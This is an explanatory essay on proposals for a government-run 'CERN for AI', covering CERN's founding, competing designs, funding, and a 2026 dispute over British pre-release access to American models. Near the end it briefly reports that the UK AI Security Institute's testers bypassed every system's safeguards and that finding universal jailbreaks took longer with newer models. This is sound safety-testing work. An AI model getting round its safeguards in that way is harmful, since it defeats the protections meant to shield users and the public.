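# Could governments build a joint international laboratory for advanced AI?

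## What a joint AI laboratory would be and what would make it feasible

A joint AI laboratory is an artificial intelligence research organisation that several governments fund and govern together. Private companies build the most capable AI systems today. Since 2017, scientists, think tanks, a few company executives and the president of the European Commission have argued that states should pool money, computing power and researchers in a shared institution, which most of them call a "CERN for AI". CERN, the European Organization for Nuclear Research, is a physics laboratory near Geneva. Governments founded it in 1954 to do fundamental research "on a scale beyond the means of any single country", in the words of Chatham House, a London policy institute. People use the name "CERN for AI" for very different projects, from a shared supercomputer for universities to a single facility with a worldwide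 monopoly on the most advanced AI.

### What it takes to build a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its time. Its developer starts with a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a vast set of adjustable numbers called model weights. During training, computers run text and other data through the network, measure how far its output is from the target (often just the next word of a document), adjust the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeat this an enormous number of times. Further rounds of training teach the model to follow instructions and solve problems. The finished model is a file of numbers, so anyone who copies the file has the model and needs only chips to run it.

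Compute is the computing power used to train or run a model. Engineers measure training compute in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations that a training run performs. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) explains that better algorithms and cheaper chips lower the cost of reaching any given level of ability each year, while the compute needed to reach the frontier keeps rising. A government that buys one large machine and runs it for a decade can therefore match an old frontier model cheaply but still fall short of the current one.

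The leading developers of advanced AI are OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and Chinese companies are competing with them. A government could also try to build advanced AI alone, through a national project that it runs or directs itself. There are several motives for building it jointly, and they do not all lead to the same kind of institution.

The most common argument for a joint laboratory is safety. A company that stops to test a model, or to fix a fault it does not understand, loses ground to rivals that carry on, so each has a reason to test less than it would like. *We can prevent AI disaster like we prevented nuclear*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, concludes that a single international facility without competitors could take the time to make its systems safe and then share the benefits among all signatories. At Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis,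 the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause in building bigger models if every other large company were willing. "I think so," he replied (*Hassabis on the future of AI*, 2026). He added that he had always hoped developers would collaborate "in a scientific way" as they neared artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do essentially all the intellectual work humans do. His answer assumed that the other companies would also be willing to pause. If they keep racing, a joint laboratory becomes another competitor and does not relieve the pressure on anyone.

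Other advocates want a joint laboratory to help Europe catch up with its competitors. *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI*, a pitch from the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, says a European institute with world-leading, trustworthy models could win the EU a multi-trillion-euro share of the market. This aim presupposes the race that the safety argument is meant to end. A laboratory founded for both purposes would have to choose between them the first time a test delayed a release.

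### Where the label came from

Gary Marcus, then a psychology professor at New York University, was the first to propose a CERN for AI in public, at the AI for Good Global Summit in Geneva in June 2017, according to the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP). He was not worried that AI was moving too fast. TelecomTV's *Reality check* (2017) quotes him telling the summit, "We are not nearly as close to strong Artificial Intelligence as many believe." That July he argued in The New York Times that university laboratories were too small and company laboratories too focused on short-term results, whereas CERN had thousands of scientists and billions of dollars, and published its findings. He proposed an international mission to teach machines to read, with the results as a public good. He cited OpenAI, which had about 50 staff, to show how tiny even the largest "open" efforts were. OpenAI has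 since become one of the companies that a joint laboratory would have to match.

European researchers took up the comparison with CERN in 2018, but their worry was that talent was leaving for the United States. One group proposed ELLIS, the European Lab for Learning and Intelligent Systems, with large centres in a few countries. Fudzilla's *AI boffins create a European superhub* reported that its founders had in mind CERN, which governments created after the war partly to reverse a brain drain in physics. *A European Vision for AI*, by Hoos, Irgens and Slusallek, called for CLAIRE, a confederation of European AI laboratories. CLAIRE would link a network of existing centres to a new central hub with computing on Google's scale. Marcus had been a lone advocate, as *A survey of the European Union's artificial intelligence ecosystem* (2021) points out, while ELLIS and CLAIRE each began with an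 open letter from the research community.

The third wave of proposals came in 2023, after ChatGPT had made the technology famous, and focused on danger. In July, *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) proposed, among other bodies, a joint safety project modelled on CERN and ITER, the multinational fusion reactor. It would give leading researchers compute and access to advanced models so that they could work on technical ways of reducing risk. *AI relevant regulation CERN*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, recorded that Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, had floated a CERN-like body and that an open petition had asked for a CERN-inspired facility. In October, Miotti (2023) proposed MAGIC, a Multinational AGI Consortium with the sole right to develop the most advanced systems. In *A CERN for AI and the global governance*, Marcus recalled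 that his 2017 argument had been about AI for medicine and wrote that he now favoured a CERN for AI safety. He still argued that some problems are too complex for any one laboratory and not profitable enough for large companies to solve. CLAIRE's *CERN for AI* page lists a sceptical letter to the Financial Times from June 2023, under the headline "Talk of a Cern for AI is just rhetoric".

### Sorting the proposals

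The Simon Institute, a Geneva think tank, has catalogued 14 prominent proposals and 3 existing projects that use the label "CERN for AI". This count comes secondhand from a reply under the LessWrong post *A CERN for AI is a distraction*, a reply that the post's author openly drafted with an AI model. By that account, the institute found four meanings: a publicly funded counterweight to commercial laboratories, an international institute that tests models for safety, a way to keep Europe competitive in compute, and a joint project to build frontier models. The finding that the label has several meanings is plausible because others reached it separately. Wright, in *CERN to CERN for AI mechanism mapping*, complained that it was unclear whether the proposals meant to promote safety or capabilities. In GCSP's *CERN for AI* (2025), the organisers of a 2025 debate in Geneva could not say whether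 the project would be a central facility, a distributed network or only a way of sharing costs.

Three questions separate the proposals better than the label does.

Membership could range from a few European states to every country that signs. Some versions rely on the middle powers, meaning countries other than the United States and China with enough money, talent or industry to matter in AI. Companies may also belong. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Brundage, who worked on policy at OpenAI, wants to pool the resources of many countries and many firms in one civilian development effort.

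Proposals differ on whether the laboratory would build frontier models. A safety-only laboratory would test and study advanced models but not build more capable ones. Other versions would build models without aiming at the frontier, or only supply computing hardware. Baldi (2024) proposes shared computing for academic science, on the scale of CERN's Large Hadron Collider or NASA's James Webb Space Telescope.

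An exclusive laboratory is a joint laboratory whose members ban the most advanced AI development everywhere else. Such a ban works like an arms-control treaty, so it requires verification, which means checking that a state or company keeps the agreement without relying on its word. The Future of Life Institute's *IAEA and CERN for AI* (2024) describes an arrangement with both parts. One facility would host all frontier training runs, while a separate agency, backed by chip import restrictions, would let countries accumulate large amounts of compute only if they accepted verifiable rules.

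| Proposal | Who belongs | Builds frontier models? | May others go on? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Leading researchers from several countries, perhaps alongside industry | No, safety research only | Yes |
| Baldi | Universities | Not its purpose | Yes |
| Centre for Future Generations | EU states and like-minded partners | Yes | Yes |
| Future of Life Institute | States that accept rules on compute | Yes | No, one facility hosts all frontier training |
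| Miotti | Signatory states | Yes | No, a moratorium covers everyone else |

A joint laboratory's purpose affects which governments must join at the start. A laboratory that works only on safety can start with a few willing governments and grow. But if the laboratory is to be the only place where frontier development is allowed, every state capable of such development must be a member when the ban on outside work begins, or there must be some way to stop those that aren't.

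### A business test for a public institution

The American research organisation RAND reviewed CERN's history in *Assessing the Value of a CERN-Like Multinational Research Organization for AI* (2025) and reduced the many overlapping descriptions of a joint AI laboratory to five organisational concepts. It proposed judging each with Porter's five forces, a framework the business scholar Michael Porter devised to show how well an organisation can hold its position in an industry. The forces are the threat of new entrants, the bargaining power of suppliers, the bargaining power of buyers, the threat of substitutes, and rivalry among existing competitors. RAND thinks this method can help identify the concepts that would deliver the greatest value and the coordination problems each would have to overcome.

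Porter's five forces framework was designed for profit-seeking firms, but it can also be applied to a treaty organisation, because a public laboratory also needs suppliers and people who want its output. In Fortune magazine, Colvin (2025) applied the framework to OpenAI and Google. He rated the threat of new entrants as weak because the barriers are high, the power of suppliers (above all chipmakers) as strong, the power of buyers as moderate to strong, the threat of substitutes as medium and rising, and rivalry as strong.

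Those ratings have different implications for a joint laboratory that wants to build frontier models. As a new entrant, it would face the barriers that protect OpenAI. It would wait for chips behind customers who order more and decide faster, unless member governments used their powers over chip exports to give it priority. Its natural users, scientists and firms in the member states, could keep buying commercial models if the public one were worse. A safety-only laboratory would avoid most of these problems because it would not compete with the developers. Its difficult suppliers would be the developers themselves, who own the models it needs to study. An exclusive laboratory would have rivals banned by law, but member states could be tempted to break the ban.

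### Six conditions

Porter's framework is of little use for analyzing treaties or espionage, which both matter here. Any kind of joint laboratory has to meet six conditions, though how strictly varies.

- Consent of the leading states. The United States and China are home to most of the leading AI firms, and either can withhold chips, models or researchers. Ho and colleagues leave open how to induce states to take part at all; a laboratory meant to end a race fails if the front-runners stay out.
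- Money and compute. The Centre for Future Generations' *CERN for AI* budgets €30–35 billion over three years for competitive computing, and Baldi thinks that university schemes of $10–100 million fall short by a factor of ten or more. A laboratory with too little compute produces models that nobody needs. Whether governments must pay for the frontier at all is itself in dispute, as Parker, Miller and Levaunt (2025), in *Who Could Fund Future Artificial Intelligence Development?*, record: some of those involved think private investors can carry the cost.
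- Staff. Relatively few people have trained a frontier model, and the companies already employ most of them, so a laboratory on civil-service pay scales could open with its machines running and no one able to use them well.
- Security. One stolen copy of the weights gives the thief everything the members paid for. The Centre for Future Generations' *RAISE the bar* argues that concentrating the work in one place makes strict security and graded access possible; it also puts everything worth stealing in one place, and every member state's staff are a possible route in.
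- Legal form. The confederation behind CLAIRE (now CAIRNE) credits CERN's success partly to its founding treaty, which secures its funding for decades and shields it from control by any one country or company, as Science|Business' *The European Commission is playing with words* reports. A weaker form leaves the laboratory exposed to the next election in its largest paymaster.
- Time to set up. Governments need years to negotiate, ratify and build. A laboratory designed around today's models may open when they are obsolete.

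The last two conflict. The treaty that makes an institution durable is usually also what makes it slow.

### Feasible, viable, desirable

People who ask whether a joint laboratory "could work" often mean three different things. The laboratory is technically feasible if it would work once governments agreed to it, meaning that the money would buy enough compute, good researchers would come, and the weights would stay secret. It is politically viable if governments would agree to it and stay committed after a change of leaders. It is desirable if the world would be better for it. Consent and legal form mainly affect viability, and the other four mainly affect feasibility. None of the six determines whether the laboratory is desirable.

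Advocates concede the political gap more readily than the other gaps. Brundage says his preferred version has a low level of "policy readiness" and lacks a detailed plan that deals with feasibility and incentives. The Effective Altruism Forum writer who backs MAGIC likewise says that what is missing is buy-in from the major countries and companies.

A joint laboratory might be undesirable even if it were practical. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* warns that concentrating the most capable AI in one institution could sacrifice the growth that comes from many firms experimenting, unless others could widely build on and deploy its systems. It also warns that central control over compute invites capture by powerful interests and, at worst, the suppression of dissent. A laboratory without a monopoly raises fewer of these concerns because rivals remain, but it also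 does less to curb the race among AI developers.

The LessWrong post *A CERN for AI is a distraction* argues against the whole idea. It argues that governments might fund a new laboratory that tries to catch up, but that this laboratory would probably trail the leaders by two or three model generations and do little for safety. It argues that a pause followed by a merger of the leading companies' efforts would help but is unrealistic, and recommends working on a treaty with red lines and an inspectorate instead. This case depends on the post's stated premise that enforcement and political will are scarcer than safety research. Someone who thinks the technical problem of controlling advanced AI is still far from solved has reason to reject that premise. For that person, a modest safety-only laboratory, which would require much less from the great powers, could be worth building even while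 the race continues.

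## How governments founded CERN

CERN grew out of two aims, according to *An account of the origin and beginnings of CERN* (1961) by Lew Kowarski, one of the physicists who planned the laboratory. After the Second World War, European physicists wanted particle accelerators, and European politicians wanted a joint venture that would visibly demonstrate European unity. Accelerators drive protons to very high energies and smash them into matter so that physicists can study what comes out. One in California began to yield discoveries in 1947, but by about 1950 no European government had shown any willingness to pay for a rival. Several of the physicists already knew how to work with diplomats because they had advised the United Nations commission that debated the Baruch Plan, a failed American scheme for international control of atomic energy.

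### From a speech to a treaty

The first public step came in December 1949, at the European Cultural Conference in Lausanne. Raoul Dautry, who ran France's atomic energy commission, read out a message from the physicist Louis de Broglie. It proposed a laboratory that several states would equip together, on a scale that national laboratories could not afford. De Broglie did not mention nuclear physics, but Dautry did. This raised a difficulty, because governments would pay for atomic research but kept it secret. The organisers settled on high-energy physics, which Kowarski calls a "close but distinct neighbour" of the secret work on uranium fission.

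In June 1950 Isidor Rabi, an American Nobel laureate, took the idea to a conference of UNESCO, the UN's agency for science and culture, in Florence. The conference passed his resolution, which authorised UNESCO to help states set up regional research laboratories. The New York Times' *An Atomic Center in Europe Is Urged* (1950) reported that UNESCO would only help start the laboratory, and the states would finance and run it.

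Pierre Auger, UNESCO's director of natural sciences, then took the unusual step of picking physicists himself instead of asking governments to nominate experts, and had them report to him personally. They started with about $10,000 from Italy, France and Belgium. By the time government delegates first met, in Paris in December 1951, the physicists had already planned two accelerators, one as powerful as any in the world and a smaller conventional one that could start operating early. UNESCO had invited all its European members, but those in Eastern Europe did not respond.

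The first commitment was small. In early 1952 eleven governments signed an agreement to plan the laboratory. It would take effect once five of them had joined and pledged $100,000 between them. West Germany promised $35,000, Norway no more than $5,000, and Denmark offered the use of Niels Bohr's institute in Copenhagen. The necessary ratifications took less than three months, and Kowarski attributes this speed to the small sums involved.

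A provisional council made Edoardo Amaldi, a physicist from Rome, its secretary-general. At a session in Amsterdam on 4 October 1952, the council chose Geneva as the site over Copenhagen, Arnhem and a suburb of Paris. According to CERN's timeline, it also decided the energy of the main accelerator at that session. Geneva's voters later approved the plan by more than 70%, after a campaign to overcome local opposition.

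The permanent convention opened for signature in Paris on 1 July 1953, and twelve states had signed by the end of the year. It could take effect only once seven states, including Switzerland, had ratified it and the ratifying states together owed at least 75% of the contributions. By late July 1954 seven had ratified, but they owed only about 45%. Neither France nor West Germany could have closed the gap alone, but both deposited their ratifications on 29 September 1954, and the convention took effect that day.

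| Founding state | Ratified | Share of first budgets | Share in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 30 December 1953 | 23.8% | 15.1% |
| Switzerland | 12 February 1954 | 3.7% | 3.8% |
| Denmark | 5 April 1954 | 2.5% | 1.9% |
| Netherlands | 15 June 1954 | 3.7% | 5.1% |
| Greece | 7 July 1954 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Sweden | 15 July 1954 | 5.0% | 2.5% |
| Belgium | 19 July 1954 | 4.9% | 2.8% |
| France | 29 September 1954 | 23.8% | 13.0% |
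| West Germany | 29 September 1954 | 17.7% | 20.4% (Germany) |
| Norway | 4 October 1954 | 1.8% | 2.5% |
| Yugoslavia | 9 February 1955 | 1.9% | Left in 1961 |
| Italy | 24 February 1955 | 10.2% | 9.6% |

The planners started work before ratification was complete. Builders began excavating the site in May 1954, and by September the organisation had 120 staff and had spent about 3.7 million Swiss francs. Most of that money would have been wasted if ratification had failed.

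### Who hesitated, and what the United States gained

Britain sent an expert to the first meeting in 1951 but formally remained an observer throughout the planning stage. After Amaldi visited London in December 1952, Sir Ben Lockspeiser, who headed the government's research department, took a leading part in drafting the convention and dividing up the costs. Britain was the first state to ratify the convention.

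The eminent physicists Bohr, James Chadwick and Hendrik Kramers also questioned whether it was practical to start a new laboratory from scratch, according to *Cern's Early History Revisited* (Khan, 2005). Others proposed building around an existing national centre, notably Copenhagen. The planners made some concessions. Bohr led a theory group that stayed in Copenhagen for the first few years, and under the convention, the laboratory was to avoid duplicating work already under way in members' institutes.

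The United States paid nothing and never joined, but its approval mattered. In *I. I. Rabi and the Birth of CERN*, the historian Krige (2004) explains that the State Department authorised Rabi's resolution, and Europeans took it as a sign that Washington would not obstruct them. The Soviet atomic test of August 1949 had already made American secrecy less useful. Krige identifies several benefits for Washington. American industry and weapons programmes had long drawn on European discoveries. Europeans could carry on basic research while American physicists went back to work on the hydrogen bomb. An open laboratory would also let American visitors find out informally what other countries' scientists could do. Above all, the laboratory would bring West German physicists back into European science while keeping them away from military work.

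That last aim shaped which facilities CERN could have. French scientists wanted a research reactor as well as an accelerator. According to *CERN's Early History Revisited* (Krige, 2005), Rabi wanted to signal that Washington would not favour a reactor, because it would have forced West Germany out.

People still argue over who deserves credit for founding CERN. The official history on CERN's website names Dautry, Auger, Kowarski, Amaldi and Bohr as pioneers and credits de Broglie with the first official proposal. Konrad Seifert, in an online essay whose reliability he himself rates as "~propaganda", says de Broglie did little beyond lending his name. He says Amaldi did most of the work, while the United States acted through proxies so that the French would feel the project was theirs. He also suspects that the Defense Department helped draft Rabi's resolution, and thinks CERN may have delayed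 French nuclear weapons by two to ten years.

Other sources support parts of Seifert's account. Khan also puts Amaldi at the centre and says he dispelled the last British doubts. Schopper (2005), in *Cern's Early History Revisited*, confirms that Rabi deliberately "bowed out" once the resolution had passed. But Schopper, a former director-general of CERN, also credits politicians and the Swiss writer Denis de Rougemont, who had pressed for a European laboratory before Florence. Kowarski credits Auger with insisting on the largest possible machine. Seifert is guessing about the Defense Department's role, and Krige's two articles mention neither that role nor a plan to slow down the French bomb. Seifert concludes that a determined organiser like Amaldi could bring about a CERN for AI, by which he means a European-hosted international effort to advance AI safely. However, Amaldi was pushing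 for something that the strongest power of the day already wanted and that required no sacrifice from it.

### The rules and the money

CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953) limits the organisation to "pure scientific and fundamental" research. CERN must have "no concern with work for military requirements" and must publish its results or otherwise make them available. Members may withhold information if they think sharing it would harm their security.

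A council of member states runs CERN. Each state may send two delegates but has one vote, and a simple majority decides most questions. Appointing a director-general or adding a large new programme needs the votes of two-thirds of all members, and admitting a new state needs a unanimous vote. Staff may not take instructions from any government. States pay in proportion to their national income, and the original convention capped any one state's share of the basic programme at 25%. A state that falls too far behind on its payments loses its vote. No member could give notice to leave during the first seven years.

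Member states have equal votes, but CERN's *Annual Progress Report of the Organization for the seventy-first financial year 2025* (2026) shows that a recommendation from the finance committee also needs the support of states that together pay at least 51% of contributions. The council takes the final decision by counting states' votes, regardless of how much each state pays.

CERN now has 25 members, according to CERN's *Our Member States*, and the United States is an observer for the Large Hadron Collider. Two members have left, Yugoslavia in 1961 and Spain in 1969, but Spain rejoined in 1983. Members owe 1.23 billion Swiss francs for 2026, according to CERN's table of contributions, and associate members owe about 44 million more. These sums do not cover the full cost of the experiments that visiting institutes run on CERN's machines, because CERN pays only part of it.

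### How far the comparison with AI holds

CERN was easier to found because its research had little commercial or military value, no private company competed with it, and its main machine cost more than any single European state would pay.

The first was partly a choice. Krige points out that in the late 1940s people still associated physics with power reactors, bombs and state secrets. The founders made their laboratory harmless by leaving out the reactor, which helped win the consent of the United States. A laboratory that builds frontier models cannot exclude sensitive uses in the same way, because a general-purpose model that helps a scientist can also write commercial software or look for weaknesses in an enemy's computer networks. CERN's founders hoped that success in high-energy physics would help national atomic programmes, but they deliberately kept atomic energy out of the joint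 laboratory. Hoos and Irgens, who want a public European research centre for AI, therefore overstate CERN's purpose when they argue that the twelve founders needed a grasp of atomic technology to secure their sovereignty and that Europe now needs the same in AI.

CERN could also do without the countries that stayed away, including those in Eastern Europe that did not respond in 1951, because it needed only enough members to pay for an accelerator. A laboratory meant to end the AI race would not have that freedom. According to Chatham House, it is arguably harder to start an international governance body now than it was just after the Second World War.

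The cost argument still holds for Europe, but not for the world as a whole, because private companies already pay for frontier computing. CERN's way of raising money has also only worked for much smaller sums. Germany's research ministry said in 2024 that it could not afford the €4–5 billion it was expected to contribute to a new collider costing about €16 billion, as Research Professional News' *After Germany lambasts plan from Europe’s nuclear research organisation* reported. If Germany paid the same share as it does at CERN, it would owe €6–7 billion of the three-year computing budget that the Centre for Future Generations proposes for a European AI laboratory.

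CERN had a recruiting advantage that an international AI laboratory would lack. A European physicist who wanted to use a world-class accelerator could go to the United States or help build one in Geneva, and Kowarski recalls young scientists leaving secure jobs on the strength of a "moral commitment". AI researchers can find the best machines at the companies that already employ them, and Chatham House warns that a public body without access to the most capable systems may struggle to attract them. Secondments might help, because a researcher might accept lower pay more readily for two years than for a whole career. Hoos and Irgens say CERN spreads knowledge by bringing in scientists who later return to their home institutions.

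CERN barely had a security problem because it published its results. Rolf Heuer, then its director-general, said that its commitments to fundamental research and open publication had made it more attractive and kept collaboration peaceful. A laboratory with valuable model weights would have to give up much of that openness. The clause on national secrets in CERN's convention offers little guidance, because it protects members' information rather than what the laboratory produces.

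CERN's legal form is the easiest part to copy. An AI laboratory could also be founded by treaty, funded by income-based contributions and staffed by people who answer to no government. Equal votes would be harder to copy. France and Britain could accept the same vote as Greece because no decision about an accelerator put their security at risk. The United States would have more reason to refuse equal votes on advanced AI, so the satellite consortium Intelsat, which weighted votes by investment, may be a closer model for a US-led laboratory.

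Founding CERN also took a long time. Four years and nine months passed between the Lausanne speech and the convention's entry into force, and the main accelerator was not ready until November 1959. This delay was tolerable because accelerators become outdated much more slowly than frontier models. The convention as amended in 1971 still listed the same machine in CERN's programme, with new storage rings attached. CERN's council still makes decisions slowly. In May 2026 it aimed to decide on the next accelerator by 2028, according to Nikhef's *CERN Council plans for decision on new accelerator in 2028* (2026). Chatham House notes, however, that AI chips and servers are modular, so an AI laboratory could add computing power much faster than physicists can build a collider.

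A defender of the analogy can still point to the founders' methods. Kowarski gives three reasons for their head start: they aimed at a specific and ambitious machine, scientists helped design the organisation from the beginning, and a cheap provisional body did real work while governments negotiated the treaty. None of this depends on physics, so governments could start a joint AI laboratory the same way, with a few million euros and a short agreement. But CERN's founders also chose a subject that governments were willing to share. An AI laboratory would need one too, and research on making models safe is the obvious candidate.

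## A joint laboratory for safety research only

A safety-only laboratory is the least demanding kind of joint laboratory, but it would depend on models that it does not own.

### Three designs

The oldest of the main designs covers more than safety. In March 2021 the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence recommended that the United States and its allies set up a Multilateral AI Research Institute. *Enhancing International Cooperation in AI Research*, a Stanford University white paper published in May 2022 by Zhang, Lawrence and colleagues, developed the recommendation into a plan. The institute would run its own laboratory for basic research, applied research and the study of how to govern AI. It would also hold conferences and offer residencies and fellowships to researchers from its member countries, which would all be "like-minded" states. An American university would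 host the institute, because constructing new buildings and setting up a new administration could take years. Researchers could rent commercial cloud computing until the institute had its own machines.

Zhang and colleagues compared three ways to pay for such a laboratory, judging each by how well the US government could sustain the funding, how soon work could start, and how easily foreign governments could contribute.

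| Funding model | Existing example | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative agreement with the National Science Foundation | National AI Research Institutes, up to $4 million a year each | Quick, flexible, open to foreign staff and money | Small sums |
| Federally funded research centre, which the government owns and a contractor runs | SLAC accelerator laboratory, $1.73 billion over five years | Large, stable funding | Slow to set up; the US government is always the main client |
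| Binational foundation living on the interest from an endowment | US–Israel Binational Science Foundation | Fewest barriers to foreign governments | Research costs outgrow the interest; sponsors have little control over timing |

They recommended starting with a cooperative agreement and perhaps converting the institute into a federally funded centre once it matured. The United States would pay the start-up costs and choose the first members, preferably only a few, to keep negotiations short. A board of member governments would set broad priorities, and an independent academic committee would pick the projects.

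This is a quick way to set up a modest institution, which would at first be an American institute with foreign partners. It also largely sidesteps the problem of getting access to companies' models. The blueprint predates ChatGPT and treats companies as possible sources of talent, data and money.

A year later, Ho and colleagues proposed an "AI Safety Project" centred on companies' models, which it would obtain through agreements with the leading developers. It would employ its own engineers, and its researchers would look for dangerous capabilities, develop training methods that make models more reliable, and work out how to release models safely. They argue that the market tends to underfund safety research because it is a public good. Unlike CERN, the project would not have to be intergovernmental. They expected the American and British governments, AI companies and civil society groups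 to start it, and membership to widen later so that developers elsewhere would use its findings. The project would publish results that bear on safety, but members could own or cheaply license inventions with commercial value.

Chatham House suggests that a public body could act as a broker, negotiating access to several companies' models at once. Its researchers could then compare the models for safety, bias and robustness, which no single company can do. The body would also need information about the models' training data and design. Chatham House thinks a legal status like CERN's would be useful, because an intergovernmental organisation has immunities that make it less exposed to political pressure than a national laboratory. But it doubts that companies' voluntary promises of access will mean much unless regulation backs them.

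### Research before regulation

In *Prioritizing International AI Research, Not Regulation*, Frazier (2024) argues that governments have rushed to write rules for a technology whose risks they barely understand. He wants a cycle in which research identifies risks, regulators act on the findings, and the rules fund research into what remains unclear. His model is American car safety. For decades, regulators relied on accident reports that often did not explain what had caused a crash. Insurers, who wanted fewer claims, then developed crash tests, and regulators used the results to tighten standards. Fewer than ten engineers and scientists at the insurers' institute design and run the tests on new cars.

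Frazier thinks this research should be international because no country has all the necessary data, compute and expertise, and because national programmes serve national aims. For example, the task force that planned America's National AI Research Resource, a shared computing service for researchers, asked for an initial $2.6 billion and wrote of maintaining "American dominance". Foreign experts and companies would have reason to hesitate before working with such a body.

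Yet Frazier does not expect a CERN for AI, meaning a central hub for studying AI's risks, to work. Several of CERN's members closed their national physics laboratories and sent the staff and money to Geneva. He sees no sign that governments would do the same with AI, which they treat as a source of military and economic power. It is also unclear what the hub should do. It could test only the models that companies submit, or it could also develop remedies, but each addition to its mission might drive members away.

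He prefers something like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), in which volunteer scientists summarise published research under the direction of 195 governments. It would cost less and suit a field whose experts are scattered. He concedes that the IPCC takes six or seven years over each assessment, which is far too long for AI, and that AI experts may not volunteer. The IPCC's finances are also fragile. It lost nearly half its annual operating budget when the Trump administration withdrew $2 million in 2017.

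Such a panel also needs research to summarise. Ho and colleagues note that a recent IPCC assessment drew on 14,000 papers, whereas scientists have published relatively little on the risks of advanced AI. They suggest pairing a panel with the Safety Project, which could supply some of the missing studies. Frazier's preferred body would be cheaper than a laboratory but could not replace one, because someone still has to run the experiments that the panel would summarise.

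### How much access researchers need

Some experiments need little access to a model. Many companies let outsiders send questions to a model over the internet and read its answers. Ho and colleagues think this is enough for designing tests and for red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a model misbehave. But mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a model's behaviour from the computations inside it, requires the model's weights and the details of its design.

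Companies have good reasons to refuse access. A researcher who has the weights can copy them, and one who has seen how a company trained a model may be able to reproduce it. A model's answers alone can help a rival train an imitation. Several of Ho's co-authors worked at Google DeepMind or OpenAI, so their doubt that companies would agree to adequate access deserves some weight. They suggest restricting membership, dividing information so that few people see all of it, and reviewing findings internally. These precautions would make the laboratory less international and its results harder for other scientists to check.

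A joint laboratory could study older models without asking anyone's permission. Interpretability research may not need the latest systems, and Ho and colleagues observed in 2023 that the most advanced models of a year earlier were already widely available. But the laboratory could not tell governments from these models whether next month's model is dangerous, which is probably what they would most want to know.

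### The American block on British testers

Governments can also withhold access, as Britain found in September 2026. Its AI Security Institute, founded in 2023, tests models before release under voluntary agreements with developers. On 1 September the American company Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to approved partners without first letting the institute test it, although comparable American bodies had received it. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of pre-release testing. Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, wrote to the chair of a parliamentary committee that Anthropic had not given any organisation outside the United States access to the model.

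On 22 September Anthropic and OpenAI both released new models. Politico then reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked the two companies to keep new models from the British institute until American authorities had tested them. The White House wanted to make sure that US systems were secure before companies shared the models with partners, according to a Reuters story in the Deccan Chronicle, *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). A senior official told Politico that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out".

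The institute had been able to test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release, so the request was about who tests first. If a company releases a model soon after the Americans finish testing it, the institute may have no time to run its own tests before the release.

It is unclear whether the request also explains the Mythos refusal. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* says it does. However, ITPro reported the refusal in early September, weeks before news of the request, and NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* says Anthropic gave the institute no explanation. British officials told the Financial Times they saw a wider protectionist shift among American technology companies.

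The Telegraph reported on 11 October that Washington had reversed its position, so American developers could again give Britain early access, according to The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*. The next day Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, confirmed that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. In a speech quoted in The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*, he credited weeks of talks with the US government and the developers, some of them at a gathering King Charles hosted in Scotland. Narayan did not name all the models, and The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* notes that ministers had never confirmed a wider loss of access. Asked whether the arrangement would last, he said a country relying on someone else's technology had to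 be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

If a close American ally with an established testing body can lose its priority access to models, a laboratory with a dozen members would be more likely to lose access too. Its founders could write a right of access into a treaty, but the United States would probably insist on a national security exception like the one in CERN's convention, and that exception would cover a case like this one. Putting the laboratory in the United States, as the Stanford blueprint proposes, would keep the models in the country, but that might not secure access either. NDTV Profit reports that earlier in 2026 the Trump administration stopped Anthropic from releasing its latest models to foreign nationals.

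American membership might help more. If American and foreign experts tested a model together, the US government would not have to choose between its own review and its partners'. But it would have to accept that other members would learn about dangerous weaknesses at the same time as its own agencies.

### Taking researchers from the companies

Ho and colleagues worry that a joint laboratory would draw safety researchers away from the companies that build frontier models. Researchers who work beside the developers understand the systems better, and a company that loses its safety staff may miss faults it would otherwise have caught. Ho and colleagues suggest dual appointments, and think the problem may fade if safety becomes a separate profession. But dual appointments would give researchers ties to industry, and Frazier points out that such ties may lead regulators and the public to distrust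 them.

The seriousness of the loss would depend on where the laboratory recruits. Ho and colleagues hope that it would attract people who do not yet work on safety. Frazier describes companies luring experts out of universities and government, so a well-funded public laboratory might also keep some researchers from joining industry.

Britain's experience suggests that outsiders can do useful work. In December 2025 its AI Security Institute published results from two years of testing. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, from the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology, summarises them. Testers found ways to bypass the safeguards of every system they examined. But the time they needed to find a "universal jailbreak", a general method of defeating a model's safety rules, rose from minutes to several hours with a later generation of models.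 The institute works with companies on strengthening safeguards, although the government's summary does not show how much of the improvement came from this work.

### Research without enforcement

The LessWrong post that called a CERN for AI a distraction argued that enforcement is scarcer than safety research. Chatham House has a milder concern that technical fixes to models could divert attention from regulation and accountability. It adds that some harms appear only once people use a system in a particular setting.

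Frazier answers that uninformed rules may be useless or harmful. His example of crash tests also supports binding rules, because the tests fed into standards that carmakers had to obey. The British institute tests under voluntary agreements, and the government did not intend its 2025 report to recommend policy. A joint laboratory with the same powers could show that a model was dangerous but could not stop the company from releasing it.

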